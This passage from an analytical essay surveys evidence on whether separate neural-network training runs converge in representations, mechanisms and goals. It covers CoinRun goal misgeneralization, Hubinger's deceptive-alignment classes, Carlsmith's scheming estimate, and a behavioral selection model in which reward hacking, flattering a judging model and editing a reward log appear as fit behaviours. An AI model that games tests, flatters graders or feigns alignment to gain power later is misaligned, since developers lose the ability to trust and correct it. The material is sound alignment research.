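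These scores need a baseline because the first token in a prompt can only attend to itself, which makes that part of the pattern the same for every head. On a two-token prompt, a head that always attends to the first token and a head that always attends to the current one would score 0.5, even though they attend to different tokens from the second position. This may help explain why scores were higher on shorter prompts. Two heads in one model can also match the same head in the other, so a high score doesn't establish a one-to-one correspondence.

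Weight decay improved consistency between runs. When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which applies this decay directly to the weights, attention heads became clearly more similar across seeds in the models with 8 and 12 layers. Perplexity hardly changed, so a developer looking only at the loss would have had no reason to prefer either optimizer.

Models can also develop the same capability in different layers. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how Pythia models with 14 million parameters use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" after "marinated" or after "friendly". Nine models trained from different seeds improved sharply at about the same steps, but the head that attended most to the clarifying word was in layer 3 in roughly half of them and in layer 4 in the others. In the main Pythia-14M model, disabling two such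 heads in layer 3 hurt performance more than disabling two other heads in that layer. Someone who found the head in one seed and disabled the head at the same position in another would often choose the wrong layer.

Coarser comparisons make runs look more alike. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) estimated how each of a small model's 16 heads affects its predictions, then used the results to plot thousands of predictions on a two-dimensional map. The same kinds of token, such as numbers and word endings, appeared in similar places on the maps for four seeds. Distances between points don't depend on the order of the heads, so this method doesn't require matching heads between runs, but it also can't show which head does what.

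Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream varied less across seeds than the heads that feed into it, which they suggest may be why runs with different heads still give similar outputs. However, they measured heads with cosine similarity and the residual stream with CKA, so the scores aren't on the same scale. Later work that made much larger comparisons shows that CKA can be misleading even on its own.

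### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) made the strongest claim that representations converge. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), their Platonic Representation Hypothesis treats pictures, texts and sounds as partial views of one underlying reality. The hypothesis is that as models get larger and better, their internal representations approach a common picture of that reality, whatever their architecture, task or type of data. This claim is far stronger than one about runs that differ only in random seed, because it covers models trained with entirely different recipes.

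A researcher can compare an image model with a language model using captioned photographs. Suppose there are 1,001 photographs. For each one, the image model identifies the ten most similar photographs, and the language model identifies the ten captions most similar to that photograph's caption. If four of the ten match, the overlap is 40%. Unrelated models would have an average overlap of 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

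Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. For measures such as CKA, which use the similarities between all pairs of inputs, the score expected by chance rises with the width of the representations relative to the number of inputs. Many studies also compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance. Both effects would make unrelated models appear to converge as they grew.

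Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling one model's data so that photographs no longer lined up with their own captions, then recalculating the score many times. They counted a real score only if it exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones, and rescaled the excess so that a perfect match still scored 1. If a study reported the best pair of layers, they repeated the whole search on the shuffled data.

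After this correction, the convergence on all-pairs measures largely disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbors remained well above chance, but the distances to those neighbors didn't agree. For example, two models might both place "trout" closest to "salmon" but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other. Their correction tests whether agreement is greater than chance, so agreement that passes the test can still be far from complete.

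Bali and colleagues compared residual streams with CKA on 100 prompts. They compared models of the same width, so chance would not create a false trend with size, but it could still raise all the scores. It is therefore less certain that the residual stream is consistent across seeds than that the attention heads vary.

Agreement also varies from one input to another. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) points out that the earlier evidence averaged over groups of inputs. It measures how similarly vision models represent a single image, and shows that selecting images by this measure can change how closely the representations of vision and language models match.

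*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes that the conflict comes from different standards of sameness. It arranges these standards from stricter to looser and describes what two models share by the set of standards they meet. The objective and the training procedure determine which standards separate runs reliably meet. For example, in a simple network that compresses and reconstructs its input, the training procedure determines whether distances between representations agree across runs. All these hypotheses concern how models represent the world, so inferring shared values from them would take a separate argument.

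### Using one run's tools on another

The rotation example shows how a tool made for one run can fail on another. A plural detector that multiplies the two numbers by 1 and 0 works on the first model, where "Dogs" is (1, 1). In the second model "Dogs" is (0, 1.41), so the same detector returns 0 and misses the plural, with no sign of an error.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how serious this is in nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random seeds. McCann used a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions and approximates a layer's activity as a combination of a few of them. Researchers use such dictionaries to look for directions that correspond to recognizable concepts. A reconstruction score of 1 means the dictionary reproduces the activity perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average.

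A dictionary from one seed scored below 0 on the other seeds through most of the network. When McCann fitted a single rotation between each pair of models, using one batch of text, scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were indistinguishable from random ones. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation makes a direction almost unrelated to the original, so a detector from one model would carry almost no information about its target in another unless the rotation was corrected for.

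The high scores after rotation don't necessarily mean that individual entries have kept their meaning. In a much smaller model that McCann studied, a dictionary scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on random noise with the same average and correlations as real activity. McCann also checked whether entries responded to the same text in both Pythia models. The average correlation was between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, depending on the layer, compared with less than 0.08 before it.

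Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Dictionaries trained separately on two seeds had matching directions without any correction, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. If one model's activity were a randomly rotated version of the other's, the best match among a few thousand directions would typically be about 0.2. Perhaps the dictionaries were alike because of something other than the models, such as a shared starting point. These results come from one researcher and small models, and need independent replication.

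Steering vectors have the same problem. Researchers add these vectors to a model's activations to push its behavior one way, for example toward positive sentiment. Vectors built on one Pythia seed disturbed other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as they disturbed the original's. McCann recommends rotating a vector before reusing it, but the reported experiments used the vectors unchanged.

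Knowing which parts matter in one model is also a poor guide to which parts matter in another. McCann trained small transformers to track nested brackets, and their outputs were almost identical in three of four comparisons. After the best available alignment, the effects of disabling each part in one model had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the others. The models shared their input and output weights, which should have made them easier to align.

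The table shows what someone who has studied one run would need in order to use the results on another.

| Result from the first run | What it depends on | What the second run requires |
|---|---|---|
| A list of units to watch or delete | Each unit's place in the layer | A new search, because the order of units is arbitrary |
| An attention head that does a known job | The head's layer and attention pattern | A search for a counterpart, perhaps in another layer |
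| A detector, dictionary or steering vector | The directions the first model uses | Both models' activity on the same inputs, a fitted rotation and new tests |
| A description of the algorithm | The procedure itself | A test of whether the second model follows it |

The same cautions apply within a single training run. A dictionary trained on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model at step 3,000 scored −0.86 on the same model at step 143,000, and 0.73 after rotation. A developer who builds a detector midway through training would need to refit or at least realign it before relying on it for the final model.

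Like average loss, a fitted rotation can look good overall and still fail on rare inputs. The fit depends on the activity that the chosen text produces. If a direction is inactive throughout that text, the fit can't locate its counterpart, and if it is active only rarely, it has little influence on the result. A developer who builds a detector for a rare harmful behavior, then transfers it to a second model using a rotation fitted on ordinary text, could get an excellent overall fit and still have the detector pointing in the wrong direction. Checking it would take examples of the second model behaving that way, and with enough of those, the developer could train a new detector instead.

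## Comparing goals

To compare the goals of two models, we have to decide what counts as a goal in a neural network. Alignment researchers use the word in two ways, and two training runs may share a goal in one sense but not in the other.

### Goals as patterns and goals as causes

On the pattern view, a goal is a description that predicts how a model chooses across situations. A game-playing model has the goal of getting coins if "it does whatever it expects to lead to coins" predicts its moves better than other descriptions of similar length. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) take this view in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They call something a motivation if it favors actions that it believes will lead to some result, and they say this describes only the system's inputs and outputs, not the machinery inside.

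On the internal view, a goal is a state inside the network that causes its choices. Hubinger talks about goals this way in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, where he imagines an agent that contains a gold coin detector and plans routes to whatever sets it off. Someone with good enough tools could find the detector, disable it and watch the behavior change.

The two views usually agree. A driver who cares about safety and one who only wants a license have different internal states, and their patterns of choice also differ, because the second has no reason to slow down after getting the license. The views disagree when an internal difference would not affect a choice in any situation.

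The pattern view and the internal view define convergence in goals differently. On the pattern view, two runs converge if the same aims best predict their choices in every situation, including those where the candidate aims favor different actions. The internal mechanism doesn't matter, so the red-square models A and D would count as having the same goals. Researchers can only test for this kind of convergence by observing more behavior, and no finite set of tests covers every situation. On the internal view, two runs converge if the same kind of internal state drives their choices. Even a perfect match in behavior wouldn't prove that, and researchers would face the same problems of alignment and detail as with any other mechanism. When a listener asked Hubinger in 2022 whether anyone could extract such a state from a network, he said nobody had any idea how.

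Both views have difficulties. The pattern view can be too permissive, because its definition of a goal fits any behavior, as Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge. By that definition, a program that always prints "hello" seeks to print "hello". Saying that two models share a goal is informative only if the goal's description is much shorter than a list of everything they do.

On the pattern view, we also have to separate goals from beliefs. Suppose a coding model loses reward because it won't hard-code an answer to pass a faulty test. Further training might make it want to hard-code answers, or believe that its developers want it to. The two changes look the same until someone convinces the model that its developers don't want hard-coded answers, at which point it should stop only if training changed its belief.

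The internal view assumes there is a distinct state to find. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers the possibility that a network's goals are a tangle of local heuristics and impulses that can't be cleanly separated from its abilities. Two such networks might have no matching parts to compare, even if they usually act alike.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) made the pattern view precise enough to calculate in a small grid world. They calculated how probable an agent's route would be if the agent were heading for some goal square, averaging over the possible squares, and how probable the same route would be if the agent had no goal and followed some other rule.

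Langosco and colleagues reported each probability as a negative logarithm, so a lower number means a better explanation. An agent that walked to where the goal used to be scored 14.1 as a goal-seeker and 30 as a system without a goal, so it counts as pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck when its starting point moved scored 72 as a goal-seeker and 69 as a system without a goal, so the explanation without a goal fits slightly better. They concede that this calculation quickly becomes unworkable in large environments, and that it's hard to choose sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals.

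### Going right or getting the coin

A model's behavior in training can fit several goals equally well. Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. An agent that headed for the coin would therefore score the same as one that headed right.

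Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The trained agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal.

*CoinRun* (2023) trained its own agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right, choosing among three moves at random. This advantage of 3.63 percentage points could have come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from partly learning to want the coin. In one example, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

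Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If an agent that only goes right misses about 45% of randomly placed coins, as in the 2023 rerun, it misses the coin in 0.9% of all levels and loses an average of about 0.09 of the 10 points available per level. Without any such levels, the two goals earn exactly the same reward, so training does not correct the agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, reports that an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level could find coins anywhere in the level.

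Langosco and colleagues found the same behavior across several random seeds. On the pattern view, these runs converged on the same goal, but one the developers didn't intend. Comparing seeds would not have revealed the problem, just as it wouldn't reveal a shortcut that every run of a classifier had learned.

They suggest that an agent is likely to learn a substitute goal if that goal depends on simpler features than the intended one or gives the agent more frequent signs of progress. In another game, an agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

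CoinRun also shows why an agent's goal can be hard to identify on the internal view. The agent had two trained parts: an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how well the game was going. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept going right, past the position the critic rated highest. The agent's goal on the pattern view was to move right, but on the internal view the agent contained two different substitutes for the intended goal. Someone who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

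### Three reasons for perfect performance

More varied training can rule out goals like "go right", but it can't rule out every unintended goal. Hubinger imagines training that is varied enough for a model to succeed only if it fully understands what its developers want. He argues that three classes of model would still perform perfectly. He explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people to follow the Bible and three people do so for different reasons:

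- Internally aligned models have the developers' aims built in. In the analogy, this is Jesus, who follows the Bible because he already wants what God wants.
- Corrigibly aligned models aim to find out what the developers want and then do it. This is Martin Luther, who studies the Bible closely in order to obey it.
- Deceptively aligned models perform well only to serve some other aim. This is Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible to avoid going to hell.

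All three give the same answers in training. On the internal view, they already have different goals. On the pattern view, their goals differ only because they would behave differently in some other situation, such as one where nobody could correct them.

Assuming that training is path-dependent, Hubinger argues that the order in which a model learns things helps determine its class. Early in training, the model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right". If training perfects these substitutes before the model understands that it is being trained, deception would not improve its performance, and it stays internally aligned. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely for complex goals, because learning about the world usually improves performance more than refining the substitutes does.

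If the model understands its training before it has learned the intended goal, it can do better by using that understanding than by relying on rough substitutes for the goal. It might adopt the developers' wishes as its aim, or it might satisfy them as a means to another end. Hubinger compares the first option to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which it takes to be its mother. The rule is simple, but a duckling raised by a human will follow the wrong animal. A model that aims to do what the developers want also has to identify the right people and the right wishes, and training may need to correct it many times before it does.

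Deceptively aligned models may also differ from one another in their goals. Carlsmith notes that a very wide range of goals would motivate good performance in training if performing well is a way to gain power. He credits Katja Grace with the objection that such a goal might drift during further training, because the reward doesn't depend on which of these goals the model has. Two runs could therefore produce models that give the same answers but have unrelated goals, and a model's goal could change during training without changing its answers.

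These are arguments about what training could produce, and Hubinger's classes are idealized. Carlsmith gives about a 25% chance that an advanced, goal-directed model trained with standard methods would perform well during training in substantial part to gain power later.

### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to predict which motivations reinforcement learning will favor. They start from the idea that training strengthens whatever produced rewarded behavior. In their terms, a cognitive pattern is a computation inside the AI that influences its actions, and a motivation is one kind. A pattern's influence is the degree to which it is responsible for those actions. One rough way to measure this would be to delete the pattern and see how much the model's action probabilities change. A motivation is fit if the behavior it causes in training gives it more influence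 in deployment.

The calculation starts from a causal graph, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a second model that judges the work. In the graph, the model's actions affect the tests and the score, and these determine the reward. The reward determines how much influence the motivation has in deployment, and that influence has later consequences, such as long-term power. To calculate a motivation's fitness:

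1. Work out which actions the motivation would lead the model to choose in training.
2. Follow the arrows from those actions to see how much influence in deployment they cause.

In an invented example, a program faces ten tests, one of them faulty. An honest solution passes nine tests and scores 6 from a judging model, for a total reward of 15. A solution that adds a special case for the faulty test and flatters the judge passes all ten and scores 8, for a total of 18. The model being trained might also be able to edit the log file that records its reward, but this wouldn't change the reward that training uses.

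| Motivation | What the model does | Reward used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Write correct code and describe it honestly | Honest solution | 15 |
| Get as much reward as possible | Special case and flattery | 18 |
| Gain long-term power, which requires influence in deployment | Special case and flattery | 18 |
| Pass every test, even faulty ones, and please the judge | Special case and flattery | 18 |
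| Make the log show a high reward, if the log is editable | Edits the log and does no work | 0 |
| Make the log show a high reward, if it isn't editable | Special case and flattery | 18 |

The two log rows show that the fitness of some motivations depends on what the model is able to do. Since reward is the only cause of influence in this graph, every motivation that earns 18 is equally fit. Mallen and Shlegeris group the fittest motivations into three families:

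- **Fitness-seekers** aim at influence in deployment itself or at something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- **Schemers** aim at something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power, and they perform well in training as a means to that end.
- **Mixtures of context-bound motives** combine narrower aims, such as passing tests when coding and sounding agreeable when chatting, which together produce the fittest behavior.

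The honest motivation in the table is less fit because the reward is flawed. Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers could narrow the gap by fixing the reward, or by changing the instructions to allow whatever the reward encourages.

Motivations within one family can also be impossible to tell apart in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) compares a model that seeks reward for a whole task with one that chooses each action for its return, the reward that follows it. If the only reward comes at the end of the task and counts in full, every action's return equals the reward for the whole task, so the two models behave identically. They might differ later, because a takeover would require many coordinated actions, and a model that chooses each action only for its own return may have less reason to coordinate them.

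### Fit behavior without a shared motive

The behavioral selection model predicts that runs will tend toward the same fit behavior, but not that they will share a motive. Mallen and Shlegeris compare it to Bayesian reasoning, where fitness is the evidence and the starting probabilities come from everything else that makes a motivation more or less likely to form. If a recipe initially makes models with mixed motives four times as likely as schemers, and the two are equally fit, selection on behavior leaves the ratio at four to one.

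Several other influences could break the tie:

- Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, because a single aim that applies everywhere may take fewer weights to represent than many narrow ones.
- Numbers may favor schemers, because many different long-term aims would all lead to scheming. One commenter objected that this argument is invalid without an account of which networks training tends to find.
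- Speed may favor mixtures, because a narrow habit needs less reasoning than a plan.
- Disuse may turn schemers into reward-seekers, because a model that never has a reason to stop pursuing reward in training may lose the reasoning that would tell it when to stop.

If these influences strongly favor one motive, all runs of a recipe could end up with it. Fitness alone gives no reason to expect this, so it would need separate evidence. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect even the behavior to be perfectly fit. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without using tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

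Testing a model after training can remove some motives and leave others. Developers can run what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which they credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers would notice. A model that seeks influence in deployment would decline because it might lose that influence by accepting, and a competent schemer would decline for a similar reason. Redwood Research warns that selecting against reward-seekers could therefore produce models with motives that are harder to detect. The models that remain would look more alike but still have different motives.

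Mallen and Shlegeris say that their behavioral selection model wouldn't be very helpful if training is strongly path-dependent, which they consider somewhat plausible. For example, a model might try a trick early on, be penalized a few times, and never try it again, even though a subtler version would have been rewarded. Each change depends on what the model was already like, so a single graph can't represent the whole process.

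Oliver Habryka objected in a comment that the model leaves out reflection, meaning a system's own thinking about what it should aim for. He expects reflection to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful AI systems. In 2026, Mallen accepted the objection and agreed that reflection and deliberation might be the dominant cause of AI motivations, but he still considered the model quite predictive, especially in the short to medium term.

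Reflection could make runs more or less alike. Two systems that start with slightly different aims might reason their way to the same conclusion, or each might build a consistent set of values around its own starting point. Rewards in training can't determine which will happen if most of the reflection takes place after training.

### What researchers have measured

Most measurements of language models' values rely on questions with a fixed set of answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and calculated how often a model chose one outcome over the other.

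They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain all of a model's choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)])

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the scaled gap between the average values into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the more valuable outcome about 84% of the time.

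Larger models' choices fit such a scale better. They also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

Two models can each have consistent preferences and still disagree. If one ranks three outcomes *x*, *y*, *z* and the other ranks them *z*, *y*, *x*, neither has cyclic preferences, but they disagree about every pair. Mazeika and colleagues also report that the preferences of different models become more alike with scale. They compared models trained with different recipes, many of them probably on overlapping text, so the result doesn't show how closely two seeds of one recipe would agree.

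The method of eliciting preferences also limits the conclusion. The models could not answer that they had no preference. A model that always answered "A" would look indifferent once its answers in the two orders were averaged, so part of the growth in clear preferences may reflect larger models being less swayed by the order of the options. The models also chose between hypothetical outcomes, with no consequences for themselves. On the pattern view, these choices cover one narrow kind of situation, and a model's choices when it acts on a real task could follow a different pattern.

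### The same opinions by different routes

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether different kinds of post-training lead to the same opinions. They used survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups differed, such as Democrats and Republicans, and trained models on mixtures with 0% to 100% of one group's answers. They compared five training routes. All began with supervised fine-tuning, and four then added preference optimization, reinforcement learning, or both in either order.

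The study measured an agreement score, which is the share of answers that matched the first group's majority among those that matched either group's majority. A score of 0.5 means the model's answers matched each group equally often. When models answered directly, all five training routes exaggerated the imbalance in the training mixture on questions that the training covered. For example, supervised fine-tuning on a mixture with 60% Democratic answers gave one model a Democratic agreement score of 0.72.

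Liu and colleagues repeated the political experiments with three seeds for each of three starting models. The typical standard deviation of the score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and route, so the overall lean was fairly stable. But two models with the same lean can give different answers, as can two models with the same accuracy. If each sides with the Democrats on 70 of 100 questions and with the Republicans on the other 30, they could disagree on as many as 60.

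The seeds also varied only the later training, which always started from the same pretrained models. Chang and colleagues found that repeating only the later training missed most of the variation in refusals between full training runs. The same might be true of opinions.

Models with the same political lean could also respond differently to pressure. The table groups models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training by their lean after the first stage. Each figure is the share of the models' Democratic answers that an intervention changed to the Republican answer.

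| Lean after the first stage | Prompt to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer | Partly undoing the last stage's changes to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 2% | 59% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |

The prompt had little effect on models that started out leaning Republican, but their new lean largely disappeared when the experimenters reduced the last change to their weights. On the pattern view, matching ordinary answers don't show that these models share a goal or value, because the models behave differently in other situations. The figures are averages over small groups of variants of one model, and survey opinions are only a partial stand-in for the aims that direct a model's actions.

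### When training introduces values

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI behavior in pretraining text affect what models choose later. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Each test question described a scenario and offered one aligned action and one misaligned action.

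Before later training, the model without these documents chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with them chose it 9% of the time. On questions about scenarios the documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% may reflect little more than the lack of a clear preference.

Tice and colleagues also varied when they added the documents, either throughout training, only during the last 9% of it, or in a short extra stage at the end. Before any further training, late additions changed the answers most. After identical further training, the model that received the documents throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only at the end. The late version used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so the two models differed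 in how much of this text they received as well as when they received it.

Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 (a high-end GPU), so Tice and colleagues didn't repeat runs with different seeds. Their error bars show how much the answers varied with the wording of the prompt, not between runs. Chance differences between seeds probably don't explain a drop as large as the one from 45% to 9%, but they could easily explain the two-point gap between early and late additions.

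None of these three language-model studies compares goals across repeated full training runs of one recipe. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with different recipes, Liu and colleagues repeated only the later training, and Tice and colleagues trained each version once. Langosco and colleagues did compare seeds, but they studied agents in simple video games and inferred the agents' goals from behavior. For language models, the closest evidence is Chang and colleagues' comparison of refusals across pretraining seeds. Refusals reveal little about goals, because models that are internally, corrigibly or deceptively aligned would all have a reason to refuse a harmful request during a test.

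## Finding where an argument changes level

An argument about training can start at one level and end at another without any sentence marking the change. Words such as "model", "solution" and "outcome" make this easy, because each can refer to a set of answers, an internal computation or an aim. Four steps make the change visible:

1. Write down the level of the evidence, along with the runs, tasks and inputs it covers.
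2. Write down the level of the conclusion.
3. If the two differ, name the bridging premise, which is the extra assumption needed to get from one level to the other.
4. Ask what supports the bridging premise, apart from the evidence in step 1.

Suppose a developer argues that either of two models is safe to release because their training runs reached the same test loss. The evidence is about loss, but the conclusion is about rare harmful responses, so the argument assumes that models with equal loss respond alike to rare requests. That assumption is unsupported because rare responses barely affect the average loss.

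An argument can validly change level when its bridging premise is proven. For example, identical computations give identical answers, and very low excess loss guarantees similar predictions on familiar text. The steps also apply to arguments that training runs end differently, since those arguments can change level just as easily.

### Grokking and the simplest model

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger cites grokking and a comparison between trained and randomly sampled networks as evidence for low path dependence. If every run reaches the simplest model that fits the data, then we can predict the goals that training produces by working out which kind of model is simplest, without following any particular run.

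Grokking is delayed generalization, in which a network fits its training examples early but gets new ones right only much later. *Grokking* (2022), which named the effect, trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible divisions modulo 97. The network's accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000 and was nearly perfect only around step 1,000,000. In Hubinger's interpretation, the long early period doesn't matter, because the network always ends with the exact method.

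This evidence is about the networks' answers. The table contains every input the network can receive, so runs that grok completely give the same answer to every input. They can still differ in mechanism. Some of Zhong's addition networks used the Clock algorithm and others used the Pizza algorithm.

The delayed improvement also depends on how the network is trained. A listener told Hubinger that grokking disappeared when the experimenters turned off weight decay, and he agreed that weight decay was probably the main cause. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They traced grokking to the overall size of the weights. Training loss is low for any weights above a certain size, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network with weights above that range can therefore fit its training examples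 long before its weights shrink enough for it to handle new ones.

The bridging premise, that training determines a model's goals in the way it determines its answers to a division table, doesn't hold. Networks that divide with perfect accuracy must give the same answers because each pair of numbers has only one right answer, but models that perform perfectly in training can still have different goals.

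### Training compared with random sampling

The other result comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual batch-by-batch training method. Mingard and colleagues wanted to know whether SGD itself makes networks generalize well, or whether most networks that fit the training data would do so anyway. They compared two ways to get a network that classifies every training example correctly:

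- Choose random starting weights and train until every example is right.
- Keep choosing random weights, with no training, until a network happens to get every example right.

The second method would take far too long, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of what very wide random networks compute.

In the main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a million networks on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits to tell odd digits from even ones. They recorded the labels each network gave to the same 100 test pictures and counted each distinct list of 100 labels as one function. There are about 10³⁰ possible lists, but the same few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given list typically differed by less than a factor of ten.

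The agreement was also fairly good for other architectures, data and optimizers. Mingard and colleagues concluded that a network's preference among functions comes mainly from how weights correspond to functions, which is set before training, and that details such as the optimizer have a smaller effect.

This experiment measured on-distribution behavior. The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test pictures on average, or about two in 100. We would expect a few tens of different lists of labels if the networks agreed on the easy pictures and varied on a handful of hard ones. For example, if every network got the same 95 of 100 pictures right and the other five were hard, only 2⁵, or 32, lists would be possible.

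The result also doesn't show that runs end alike, because random sampling can predict how likely each outcome is even when there are many outcomes. If 30 lists shared 90% of the probability equally, each would have a probability of 3%, and two runs would produce the same list only about 3% of the time. Hubinger's talk describes the comparison as between the probabilities of a particular final set of weights, which is a much stricter kind of sameness than 100 matching labels.

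To get from here to goals, Hubinger imagines a model with three parts: a picture of the world, a procedure for planning, and an objective. Any model that performs perfectly in varied training needs roughly the same picture and the same procedure, so only the objective differs in length:

- An internally aligned model's objective has to spell out everything the developers want.
- A corrigibly aligned model's objective has to identify whose wishes count and where to find them.
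- A deceptively aligned model's objective can be any simple long-term aim, such as making paperclips, because the model works out for itself that it should perform well for now.

Hubinger concludes that the deceptive model is the simplest if the developers' wishes are complicated. He accepts that its extra reasoning makes it slower, but he expects developers to favor simplicity over speed because simple models generalize better. He also says that real models may not divide neatly into these parts, and that simplicity and speed are only two of the influences on what training produces.

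Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity differently, by how many inputs have a very similar input nearby that gets a different label, so a simple function changes its answer in few places. The argument works only if networks that favor such functions also favor objectives with short descriptions. An experiment on odd and even digits can't test that, because its networks have no objectives to compare.

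The result may not extend to large language models either. A commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* noted that no large-scale system uses plain SGD, and that weight decay seems to strongly influence what networks learn. Mingard and colleagues tested several other optimizers, but only on small networks with two-class tasks.

### Fine-tuned copies and failed runs

Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence can also be used to argue about goals. He cites McCoy's 100 copies of BERT, which matched on familiar sentences but varied widely on some unfamiliar ones. He also cites reinforcement learning, where repeating the same setup sometimes produces a capable agent and sometimes one that has learned almost nothing. The argument is that if small accidents have such large effects, a model's goals must also depend on the path it took through training.

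The variation between reinforcement learning runs is in reward, which is closer to the level of loss than to the level of goals. One agent's failure to learn to play doesn't show whether two agents that did learn have the same goal. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained from several seeds all headed right instead of seeking the coin, so successful runs can share a goal even though reinforcement learning is known for unreliable training.

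McCoy's result is closer to the conclusion because it concerns unfamiliar inputs. On the pattern view, differences in behavior on unfamiliar inputs could be differences in goals, but only if the candidate aims favor different choices on those inputs. A model's judgment about whether "The driver thanked the cook" follows from another sentence shows how the model reads, and an honest model and a deceptive one could read the same way. The argument is missing the premise that if a training recipe leaves a model's reading rule open, it also leaves the model's aims open.

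How much runs vary also depends on the architecture. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* describes a classification task that a model can solve by counting or by following a hierarchy. For example, the string "(())" has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and is properly nested, but ")(" only has equal numbers. If training never includes strings like ")(", both rules fit the training data. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical rule. Transformers learned different rules depending on the seed and settings. Evidence that one type of network varies is therefore weak evidence that another does, even on the same task.

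### Induction heads

One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* offered induction heads as evidence against path dependence. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Okafor" appears in a story and "Mrs" appears again later, the head finds the earlier "Mrs" and raises the probability of the word that followed it, "Okafor". In an ordinary transformer this takes two attention heads in different layers. One records, for each token, which token came before it, and the other uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs".

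Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed in every size of model with more than one layer, during a short period roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, as measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats afterward, whatever the size of the model.

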